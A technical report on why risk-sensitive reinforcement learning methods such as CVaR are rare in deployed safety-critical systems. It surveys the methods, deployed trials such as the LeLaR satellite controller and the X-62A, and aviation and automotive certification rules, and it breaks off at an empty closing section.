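# Why risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is rare in safety-critical deployment

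## Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and its alternatives

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making program to limit its worst outcomes as well as to do well on average. Researchers have proposed them for safety-critical systems, such as robots, aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants, where a rare bad outcome can injure people or wreck equipment. Few deployed systems of this kind appear to use them.

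In ordinary reinforcement learning a program, the agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. One run from a starting state to an end (a landing, a finished delivery, a crash) is an episode. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one episode, usually discounted, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ between 0 and 1:

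$$Z = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

A policy's return, Z, is a random variable that differs between episodes because the environment is partly random. Choosing the best policy therefore requires a way to compare distributions of returns. Risk-neutral training compares their averages and looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Z]. The expected return from any state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted expected return from the state that follows. This relation, the Bellman equation, makes the average a convenient choice as well as a natural one, because it lets an agent learn about long-run returns one step at a time.

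Risk-neutral training maximizes the average return, so it can favor a policy with rare but severe losses. For example, policy A returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, for a mean of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, while policy B always returns 4. Risk-neutral training selects A. That is the right choice if −500 represents a crate of smashed parcels, because the operator earns more over thousands of deliveries. But if it represents a collision with a pedestrian, the operator may find A unacceptable, and further training will not help because A does have the higher average.

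### Measuring the tail

A risk measure is a function that turns a distribution of returns into one number. The simplest one for the bad end is value at risk (VaR), the return that marks the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

For policy A at α = 0.05, the value at risk is 10. The disaster has a probability of only 1 percent, so the 5th-percentile outcome is still a good one. Value at risk is meant to measure safety, yet the disaster does not affect it here, and it ranks A above B by a wider margin than the mean does.

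Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the whole of the worst fraction and not just reading off its edge. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the definition for rewards, where F⁻¹(u) is the return at quantile u:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The worst 5 percent of policy A consists of the 1 percent at −500 and another 4 percent at 10, so its CVaR is (0.01 × −500 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92. Policy B still scores 4, so a CVaR learner picks B. At a risk level of α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible return. For any α above 0.01, the CVaR of A is 10 − 5.1/α, which drops below 4 once α is under 0.85, so even very mild caution reverses this choice.

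Many papers work with costs rather than returns, so the bad tail is the upper one, and some write "CVaR 95" for what this report writes as α = 0.05. A popular shortcut computes CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. It is valid only when the probability of a return exactly equal to the value at risk is zero. Policy A has a positive probability of returning exactly 10, its value at risk, and never returns more than 10, so the shortcut averages all its returns and gives 4.9, the plain mean.

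The entropic risk measure takes another route. It passes every return through an exponential, so that low returns weigh far more than high ones, then averages and converts back:

$$\rho_\beta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta Z}\right]$$

Here β sets the degree of caution, and a negative β makes the agent seek risk. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the same measure for costs and expand it for small β. For returns, the expansion is the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Policy A has a variance of about 2,575 and policy B has none, so B becomes the better choice before β reaches 0.001, and at β = 0.01 policy A is worth about −87. At β = 1 the calculation involves e⁵⁰⁰, a 218-digit number that is far too large for the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) identifies the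 exponential as a source of instability in training, because the gradients grow in proportion to the exponentiated return.

### Learning the whole distribution

An agent needs more than an estimate of the mean return to compute any of these risk measures. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic, the part of the agent that predicts returns, learns a whole distribution of returns for each action. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) turned the version of the Bellman equation used for this into a practical algorithm. If the critic outputs 100 equally likely quantiles, their average is the mean, the average of the lowest five is an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.05, and the entropic measure is computed from the average of their exponentials.

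A distributional agent is not necessarily risk-sensitive. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that other recent distributional agents had learned the full distribution of returns because doing so improved performance, but had used only its mean to choose actions. Their own network takes a quantile level as an input, so a user can make the agent cautious by sampling only low levels. Anyone counting risk-sensitive deployments therefore has to check how each agent chooses its actions, not just whether it has a distributional critic.

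Acting on the low quantiles at each step does not optimise the CVaR of the whole episode. Rawat (2026) overstates the method in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* by describing it as yielding a CVaR-optimal policy. As *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes, whole-episode CVaR does not break down into a CVaR problem at each step. Whether an episode ends up among the worst 5 percent depends on what has already happened, and a critic that receives only the current state lacks that information. One remedy is to add a variable to the state that tracks the history, but the theory behind this approach has also needed correction. Rawat reports a 2023 result by Hau and colleagues that popular CVaR decompositions remain suboptimal however finely they are computed.

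Rawat also ran a small test of the recipe on an inventory problem with occasional spikes in demand. He trained one network, then used it to order stock based on either all quantiles or only the lowest 5 percent. Averaged over ten training runs, the cautious version improved the CVaR from −57.5 to −55.3 without lowering the mean return. Solving the same problem exactly with dynamic programming gave a CVaR of −51.5. In this toy case, ordinary learning error worsened the CVaR more than the choice of risk measure improved it.

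### Fifty years of methods

Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential criterion for sequential decisions in 1972, before reinforcement learning took its current form. Control theorists developed it for systems with known dynamics, and it was linked to learning only later. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) objected that optimising for the single worst case was typically too restrictive, and that exponential utility offered no obvious way to learn without a model of the environment. They transformed the temporal differences, the step-by-step errors between predicted and observed returns, instead of the return itself, so that bad surprises move the estimate more than good ones.

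CVaR came to reinforcement learning in the 2010s from finance and operations research. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, derived a gradient for an objective that combines mean and CVaR, and proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) put CVaR in a constraint instead, again with local guarantees. Global guarantees are hard to obtain for risk criteria. Prashanth and Fu cite a proof that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard (in practice, intractable for large problems) even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. In 2026, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* still lists sample inefficiency as a main obstacle.

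### Four things called "safe"

The label "safe reinforcement learning" covers risk measures and some quite different techniques. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it broadly enough to include them all, as learning in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". The "and/or" allows for at least four distinct promises.

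Optimising a risk measure means seeking the best achievable tail, given the distribution of outcomes in training. It does not rule anything out, so the agent will accept bad outcomes when the alternative scores worse. If policy B always returned −100, the CVaR learner would go back to A, despite A's disasters, because A's CVaR of −92 is better. Maximising the mean subject to a minimum CVaR is also risk-sensitive training, and it can reject a policy outright, but it constrains an average over the tail and does not limit single outcomes.

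Another approach is to limit expected cost. The designer defines cost as a second signal, and the agent maximises expected return while keeping the expected total cost under a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations, in part because cost then obeys the same equations as reward. Suppose a disaster costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the limit is 0.005. Policy A, with an expected cost of 0.01, breaks the limit. The optimal solution is to toss a fair coin before each episode and run A on heads and B on tails, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.005 and a mean return of 4.45. Yang, Simão and colleagues warn that limits on expected cost can be hazardous because they disregard the tail of the cost distribution, and they constrain the CVaR of the cost instead. If each visit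 to an unsafe state costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the simpler limit does bound the chance of any unsafe visit, because that chance cannot exceed the expected number of visits. But a dented bumper and a death count equally unless the designer assigns them different costs.

Hard constraints forbid the trade altogether. In Wachi and colleagues' strictest formulations, the cost must stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. The usual way to enforce this is a shield, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces those that could break the constraint. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) promise that the system will obey its formal safety specification during and after learning, however badly the learner behaves. The designer must supply that specification and a conservative abstraction of the environment,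 a simplified model that still includes everything the real environment might do. The shield does not protect against hazards missing from either one. For policy A, someone would need to know in advance which actions could lead to −500.

Robust training addresses uncertainty about the model itself. The designer specifies a set of plausible environments, and the agent maximises its expected return in the worst of them. The mean of policy A falls to 4 if the probability of disaster is about 1.2 percent instead of the estimated 1 percent, so a robust learner that allows for an error of that size picks B. The guarantee holds only for environments in the chosen set, and even there the protection can be modest. In Rawat's simulation of a household that saves against uncertain income, an ordinary policy lost 76.0 percent of its value when incomes were worse than in the training model, and the most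 robust policy lost 71.5 percent. A policy given the true incomes lost 39.2 percent.

Robust training and risk measures are closely related mathematically. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR equals the expected result under the worst distortion of the environment's probabilities, within a budget spread over the whole episode. At α = 0.05 the budget is 1/α = 20, so an adversary may make any outcome up to twenty times as likely. Raising the probability of disaster from 1 percent to 20 percent gives policy A an average of 0.2 × −500 + 0.8 × 10 = −92, the same figure as before. The entropic measure has a similar robust equivalent. CVaR therefore has a better claim to handling model error than its definition suggests, but at any risk level it gives no weight to a failure that never occurs in the training model, because multiplying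 a probability of zero still gives zero.

Engineers can combine these techniques, for instance by putting a shield over a policy trained on CVaR. But a risk-neutral policy with a shield also counts as safe reinforcement learning.

### Two gaps

The first of two gaps to explain is between the use of classical control and the use of reinforcement learning of any kind. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a proposal for certifying learned controllers in continuous industrial processes, starts from the observation that reinforcement learning does well in simulated process optimisation but rarely reaches production in safety-critical settings. It also notes that an operator who wrongly deploys a controller risks a safety violation, while one who holds back bears only the drawbacks of staying with the fallback. This asymmetry is a reason to refuse a learned controller whatever its training objective.

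The second gap is between risk-neutral and risk-sensitive systems within deployed reinforcement learning. An explanation of the first gap may not explain this one. If a regulator will not approve a neural network as a flight controller, that rules out CVaR and risk-neutral policies alike, so it cannot explain a preference between them. Conversely, tail estimates that are too noisy to trust would count against CVaR but not against risk-neutral training, so they cannot explain why so little reinforcement learning is deployed at all.

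The two gaps are easy to confuse because the first, the small number of learned controllers in safety-critical roles, would by itself make risk-sensitive systems scarce. Suppose engineers had deployed twenty such controllers, and one research project in twenty used a risk measure. One risk-sensitive system among the twenty would match the share in research, so there would be no second gap. The second gap exists only if risk-sensitive methods make up a smaller share of deployed controllers than of research projects, which is hard to measure with so few deployments. The gaps may also interact. If operators accept learned controllers only where some other mechanism already limits the damage, the deployed systems are the ones where a risk measure would add the least protection.

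## What has been deployed

The rarity of risk-sensitive deployment depends first on how much reinforcement learning of any kind is used outside the laboratory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) tried to assess this for robots by giving each paper it reviewed a level from 0 to 5. Level 0 means the method has run only in simulation. Level 1 means it has been tested in limited laboratory conditions, and level 2 in diverse ones. Level 3 means it has been tested in confined real-world conditions, and level 4 in diverse ones. Level 5 means it is used in a commercial product.

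These grades are rough, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. They relied only on each paper's own account, many papers describe a single real-world trial, and the levels don't account for task difficulty. They also looked for work with some real-world success, so the mix of levels makes the field as a whole look more mature than it is. Their charts show no paper above level 4 in locomotion, navigation or manipulation. The evidence for products comes from announcements by companies such as ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics, which report using reinforcement learning to control four-legged robots. These announcements are the best evidence of routine use, but they give the least detail about methods.

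The survey cannot fill the second gap because Tang and colleagues sort papers by task, problem formulation, solution method and level of success, but not by whether the objective included a risk measure. Later work also uses maturity scales. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) uses nearly the same six levels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has its own scale. It places many papers at Level 1, based on judgment rather than a count, and advises that safety-critical systems go no further than Level 4 without rigorous domain review.

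Reinforcement learning has been more successful on four-legged robots than on two-legged robots and quadrotors, partly because four-legged robots have cheaper hardware and more stable dynamics, and partly because their control errors are less likely to end in catastrophic failure. In wheeled navigation, most commercial systems in 2024 still ran classical software, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the poor safety, interpretability and generalization of learned policies. They found few real-world successes in urban driving or outdoor drone flight, where crashes are expensive.

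### LeLaR: a learned controller in orbit

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite in orbit that two German universities had developed as a testbed. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) presents the maneuver as the first practical proof that an attitude controller trained by deep reinforcement learning can work in orbit. An earlier project on another small satellite, OPS-SAT, had tested a network in full control only in simulation and on the ground.

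The controller described in *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reads 39 numbers once a second, including the pointing error and the wheel speeds. It then sets the torque on three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by accelerating in the opposite direction. The team trained it entirely in simulation with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that maximizes the expected return, and included no risk measure in the objective. The reward is high when the satellite is within about 1 degree of its target, moderate while it is closing in, and usually negative when it drifts away.

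There is caution in it all the same. After launch the mission tightened its safety limits and capped rotation at 20 degrees per second on each axis. The first version of the controller flew on 30 October without having trained on that limit. The team then trained it further, for a billion simulated control steps (about 32 years of flight at one step per second), and added a penalty for fast rotation:

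$$p = 5\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max\left(0,\ |\omega_k| - 10\right)^2$$

Here ωₖ is the rotation rate around axis k in degrees per second. Because the excess is squared, a steady excess of 2 degrees per second on one axis incurs a penalty of 20 per step. An excess of 4 half the time and none the other half has the same average, but its penalty averages 40 per step. An agent that maximizes plain average reward will therefore avoid wide swings in rotation rate. This makes it averse to risk in a physical quantity, although the reward term would not normally be listed as a risk measure.

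A separate module, the Safety Cage, ran alongside the controller. It limited wheel speed and torque, monitored the rotation rate, and would have switched the controller off at any breach. The satellite would then have stayed idle rather than returning to its ordinary controller. Idling is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. The Safety Cage never had to intervene. Operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

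The first maneuver took 114 seconds to bring all three axes within 1 degree of the target, and the satellite stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the record. On 17 December the retrained controller completed seven maneuvers in a row. It settled in 66 seconds on average, compared with 34 seconds in simulations of the same maneuvers. The wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not model, such as not responding to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up. The team had varied the satellite's inertia and sensor noise during training (domain randomization), and the controller worked with the real wheels without further adjustment.

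InnoCube's ordinary controller, a simple rule that sets torque from the current error and rotation rate, met the 1-degree criterion in only three of seven such maneuvers. The comparison is not a fair one, and Djebko and colleagues do not present it as fair, because engineers had tuned that controller for a mission whose strictest requirement was 17 degrees. All the errors were also calculated from the satellite's own gyroscope readings, without an outside reference such as a star tracker.

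A risk-neutral objective, with penalties for dangerous behavior and a separate cutoff, was enough to get a learned controller into orbit and through its tests. The university concludes that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions", but a few short sessions on a satellite that is safe when it tumbles are limited evidence for that.

### The X-62A: learned agents in a dogfight

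The X-62A is a US Air Force test aircraft. Under a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, machine-learning agents flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in under a year. The team began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

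Kohler does not give the agents' training objective, so it is unclear whether they used a risk measure. He describes them only as machine learning, so it is also unclear how much of their training was reinforcement learning. He does not report who won the dogfights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently of its software and take over, but they never did so during the dogfights.

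That is a good result, but 21 flights are too few to show much about rare failures. An agent that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would still complete 21 flights without a rescue about 11 percent of the time. The actual evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the team kept changing the software and Kohler does not say how many of the flights included a dogfight. If the 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft closed 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so the pilots had to predict the agent's moves well before the closest pass.

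LeLaR and the X-62A are both demonstrations. Neither put a learned controller into routine service.

### Robots, cars, plants and markets

Legged robots are the clearest example of reinforcement learning in a product. Companies report using it in four-legged robots for industrial inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue. The most mature controllers in the research literature are mostly trained in simulation with PPO, and Tang and colleagues report none that uses a risk measure.

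Reinforcement learning for driving had reached the trial stage by 2024. In one field test, 100 vehicles used a learned cruise control to smooth traffic, within thresholds that engineers had set by hand. An earlier lane-following policy learned to drive as far as possible before the safety driver intervened. Tang and colleagues mention no risk measure for either system.

Reinforcement learning for industrial processes has been tested both in simulation and in live trials. *DEPLOY-RL* was tested in simulation, on a digital twin of a papermaking plant and a public chemical-process benchmark. Its caution comes from a statistical gate that determines whether a trained policy may run at all. The gate's false-approval rate was 4.4 percent, and when the result is inconclusive, the plant stays with a conventional controller.

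The live trials concerned cooling. Rawat describes how Luo and colleagues ran a learned controller called BCOOLER on the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use building for about three months each. It chose settings for the existing controllers to track and cut energy use by 9 and 13 percent, while keeping to the comfort limits about as often as the old system. An ensemble of networks predicted each constrained sensor reading. The controller allowed an action only if

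$$\mu + k\sigma \le u$$

where μ is the ensemble's average prediction, σ the disagreement among its members, k the weight on that disagreement and u the limit. If no action passed, control went back to the building's old rules. Rawat calls this a pessimistic margin. It has the form of a risk measure, an average adjusted for spread, but the spread is between models' predictions of a sensor reading and not between possible returns. Under a strict definition BCOOLER is not risk-sensitive. An engineer who had to explain its caution to a building manager might find the distinction academic.

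Rawat's trading example is a 2006 study that simulated selling a block of shares using a year and a half of historical NASDAQ data. He reports no risk measure for it. His confirmed deployments are in other areas of business, such as ride dispatch, hotel pricing and stock replenishment. Alibaba's system manages more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A risk-neutral objective is sensible there, as with the smashed parcels, and its use is not evidence that engineers considered a risk measure for a dangerous system and rejected it.

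### How far the record goes

The first gap is well supported, at least up to 2024, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. The satellite, the chillers and the lane-following car are the only physical systems above with a clear published objective. None of the three used a named risk measure, and all were trials.

None of the three deployed systems uses a risk measure, but a sample of three provides almost no evidence. If deployed systems used risk measures at the earlier example's rate of one in twenty, three picked at random would all lack one about six times in seven. At that rate, it would take 59 deployed systems, all without a risk measure, to make chance an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 percent threshold. Even at a rate of one in five, it would take 14.

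More searching may not turn up deployed risk-sensitive systems, because companies seldom publish their systems' objectives. For some impressive demonstrations by humanoid robot makers, Tang and colleagues found no technical report showing whether the robots used reinforcement learning. Rawat does not count Google's data-center cooling, a famous industrial example of reinforcement learning, as confirmed, because he has no public primary source showing that the cooling was run by a reinforcement-learning controller rather than a predictive one. Alibaba's preprint on stock replenishment omits implementation details for confidentiality. Outsiders who cannot tell whether a system used reinforcement learning are unlikely to find out its risk level.

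A search for "CVaR" or "risk-sensitive" would also miss caution described in other terms, such as the squared rotation penalty in LeLaR and the pessimistic margin in BCOOLER. Risk sensitivity looks absent if only named risk measures are counted, but it would look common if every such device were included, since almost any reward for a physical machine penalizes something dangerous.

None of the public accounts reviewed here describes a safety-critical system in routine operation with a named risk measure in its objective. Engineers may be avoiding risk measures, or they may be using them without saying so publicly. There may also be too few learned controllers in dangerous jobs for an example to have appeared.

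## The case that certification is the barrier

Learned controllers may be rare in safety-critical work because authorities have no accepted way to approve them. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, call the lack of guidelines the main factor holding these methods back in air transport. *DEPLOY-RL* gives much the same reason for industrial processes. Both works go on to propose a certification method, so we would expect them to identify the lack of one as the problem, but the rules in aviation do support their explanation.

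The argument applies to risk-sensitive training because an authority approves a finished system on evidence that it meets stated requirements, and the training objective is only part of that system's history. A policy trained on CVaR and one trained on the average return are both files of network weights, and they face the same tests. The CVaR objective may well have produced a safer policy, but the applicant still has to show that the policy is safer, and once that is shown, the objective adds no further evidence. A team therefore gets no credit for having used a harder training method.

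### How airborne software earns approval

Before anyone writes code for an aircraft, engineers work out what would happen if each function failed. The severity of the worst effect sets the function's design assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. Level B covers hazardous failures, level C major ones, level D minor ones, and level E those with no effect on safety. Developers must produce more evidence for higher levels.

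The usual target for the probability of a catastrophic airliner failure is about one in a billion per flight hour. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, requires a disciplined development process that an auditor can follow through its documentation. It assigns no failure rate to code, and nobody demonstrates that software meets the one-in-a-billion target by counting failures.

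Suppose an autopilot is required to disconnect when its two airspeed readings differ by more than 20 knots. The developer breaks this requirement into more detailed ones, writes code for each and tests the code against it. The code is traceable if an auditor can follow the airspeed requirement to the few lines that implement it, and follow any line back to the requirement that justifies it. A line without a requirement is a problem even if it works, because it may do something nobody asked for.

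Structural coverage is a check on the tests. The developer runs them and records which parts of the code they exercised. Any code that no test reached either needs a test or is unnecessary.

Neither check works on a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behavior emerges from training and not from written requirements, and that nobody can link a particular weight to a particular requirement. If a network has learned the 20-knot rule, the rule is spread over thousands of weights that also produce the rest of its behavior. Coverage fails because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 percent coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which hope to fly this technology, so they have no obvious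 reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to certify than supervised learning. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that come with correct answers, so an auditor can inspect the examples and measure the error on new ones. A reinforcement learner has no list of correct actions and must find them by interacting with its environment. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the actions it settles on are often unpredictable, and that retraining can change the weights throughout the network, which leaves the applicant with a new model to certify. The LeLaR team retrained its satellite controller after the first flight, which would have required a second approval under a regime like this one.

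### Rules for learned models

Regulators are writing substitutes for traceability, but most early drafts leave out reinforcement learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on "learning assurance", planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model copes with inputs it has not seen. The applicant also declares the conditions in which the model may operate. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest guidance, those conditions serve as a proxy for traceability. The applicant can't show which rule produced an output, but can show that the developer built and tested the model for the conditions in which the output arose.

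Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, EASA will accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none in components at level A or B. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which has worked on the subject since 2019, is developing an industry standard with similar limits. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives the scope of the August 2025 draft as non-adaptive models from supervised learning, up to level C. "Non-adaptive" means that the model no longer learns once it is in service. A reinforcement learning policy meets that condition if its developer freezes it after training, but the restriction to supervised learning still excludes it.

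The committee planned to publish the first issue of ED-324 in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in the second. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work list, still showed ED-324 as a draft due at the end of December. It also listed a gap analysis on reinforcement learning, an inventory of what the standard lacks, with a target of June 2027. Guidance to fill the gaps would presumably come later.

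EASA is drafting regulations in parallel. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It deals with supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations). Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published a second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

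In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with consultation open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and also covers advanced automation, where no person need be present. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but it gives manufacturers an idea of what to prepare for. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, bases the work on Issue 02, from March 2024, which concentrated on supervised learning.

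The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has handled certification case by case. Its best-known example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose this function because the stakes were low, since it is at level D and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance, but it did not relax its requirements even though the network was a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no rule that would keep a frozen reinforcement learning policy from taking the same route. But a policy that learned its own behavior usually lacks an obvious standard of comparison, such as the algorithm that the Collins network replaces.

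### Could a cautious objective earn credit?

The FAA differs from EASA in focusing on evidence about the trained model itself: how closely its outputs match the expected ones, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, and how sensitive they are to small changes in the input. The FAA also asks how the model behaves outside its intended conditions and whether the data cover all valid inputs, but not how the developer scored returns during training. It has criticized the draft ED-324 for emphasizing the development process at the expense of the deployed product.

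EASA does consider the training process, so a CVaR objective could in principle earn certification credit. An applicant may claim that the process reliably produces safe models, but must then qualify the training environment, including its hardware and software libraries. For CVaR, the applicant would have to show that the training software computes the risk measure correctly and that training improves it. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible, and testing the finished policy would probably be cheaper.

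Proposed Issue 03 contains another possible source of credit. According to the blog summary, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step for this "net safety benefit", except where failure would be catastrophic. A policy with lower tail risk might qualify, but a risk-neutral policy with the same record would receive the same credit, because the credit depends on the demonstrated improvement.

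So "no credit" describes the FAA's position fairly but slightly exaggerates EASA's. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks applicants for evidence of performance in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A risk measure could help produce good results in the edge cases, but it could not replace those results as evidence.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers' standards leave more room for argument. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but still aren't good enough, such as a camera system that misreads a white truck against a bright sky. Many mistakes made by a learned driving policy would fall under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both approaches to AI, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly.

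ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring hard constraints. Its safety goals often state what a vehicle must not do, such as brake hard without cause. It also sets target failure rates, but only for random hardware faults. For the most dangerous functions, the target is fewer than one failure per 100 million hours. Like DO-178C, it sets no failure rate for software. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, which may be a rate of harmful events, and must justify it. UL 4600 is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a similar argument about the AI component. None of these four standards prescribes a training objective.

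An argued safety case suits a risk measure about as well as any format could. A developer could cite CVaR training as one reason among several to expect few severe failures, and an assessor could give that reason whatever weight it deserved. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to approve a learned driving policy before it goes on sale. Yet urban driving is one of the areas where Tang and colleagues found few real-world successes for reinforcement learning, so something other than a lack of certification rules must be holding it back there.

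### Two attempts to supply the evidence

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety argument for a reinforcement learning component. It is adapted from an existing method for supervised learning. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. The data stage changes the most. A reinforcement learner has no fixed dataset to audit, so this stage instead produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see.

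Imrie and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. They trained it with a standard risk-neutral algorithm and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 more from random positions and 250 from positions close to the obstacle.

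| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed everything until the verification team chose awkward starting positions, and then it failed two requirements out of three. The procedure therefore did its job and sent the developers back to an earlier stage. (The goal-reaching failure is weak evidence by itself. With 250 trials, a true rate of 60 percent would often give a result as low as 57.6.)

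The unsafe-zone requirement limits the vehicle to 20 time steps in an unsafe zone on every mission, but Imrie and colleagues checked it against the average over missions. If two missions in three spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the third spent 38, the average would be 16 and the vehicle would pass, although a third of its missions had broken the limit. The CVaR over the worst third of missions would be 38, well above the limit. Even a method designed to assure reinforcement learning can therefore turn a limit on each mission into a risk-neutral score. A risk measure would have been useful in the test whether or not anyone had used one in training.

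DEPLOY-RL does put a risk measure in the test. It simulates a trained policy under many combinations of noise, delay and other disturbances, and scores each scenario as

$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\mathrm{rec}}}{H}\right)$$

where v is the rate of constraint violations, t_rec is the time the process takes to recover and H is the length of the episode. CVaR here measures a cost, so higher is worse. A policy fails a scenario if its score is below 0.8. With a perfect record on the other two terms, it would pass as long as the CVaR term stayed below about 0.67, so the tail counts but has no veto.

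A policy counts as unsafe here if it fails in more than 5 percent of the scenarios expected in operation. The gate predicts that failure probability and adds a margin calibrated on 500 other policies. It approves the policy if the total is at most 5 percent, rejects it if the prediction alone exceeds 5 percent, and otherwise abstains. In simulation, its rate of wrong approvals was 4.4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing gate. The rate rose to 19.4 percent when operating conditions differed by 30 percent from the assumed ones and nobody recalibrated the gate.

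The tolerated failure probability of 0.05 is per scenario, while aviation's target of one in a billion is per flight hour. A simulated papermaking episode lasts eight hours, so if the risk is spread evenly, a 5 percent chance of failure per episode is about one failure in 160 hours. That is some six million times the rate that aviation tolerates for catastrophic failures. The comparison is unfair to DEPLOY-RL, since a failure there may only mean paper with the wrong moisture content, and the DEPLOY-RL paper warns against using the gate in place of certification in aviation or medicine. But adjusting the settings cannot close a gap of that size, because observing such rare failures would take an infeasible number of test hours.

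The gate can test any trained policy, whatever its objective. The comparison included five reinforcement learning algorithms, four of them designed for safety, but none trains on CVaR. An obvious next experiment is to train one policy on the tail measure used in the test and another on the average, and see which passes more often.

### Which gap does certification explain?

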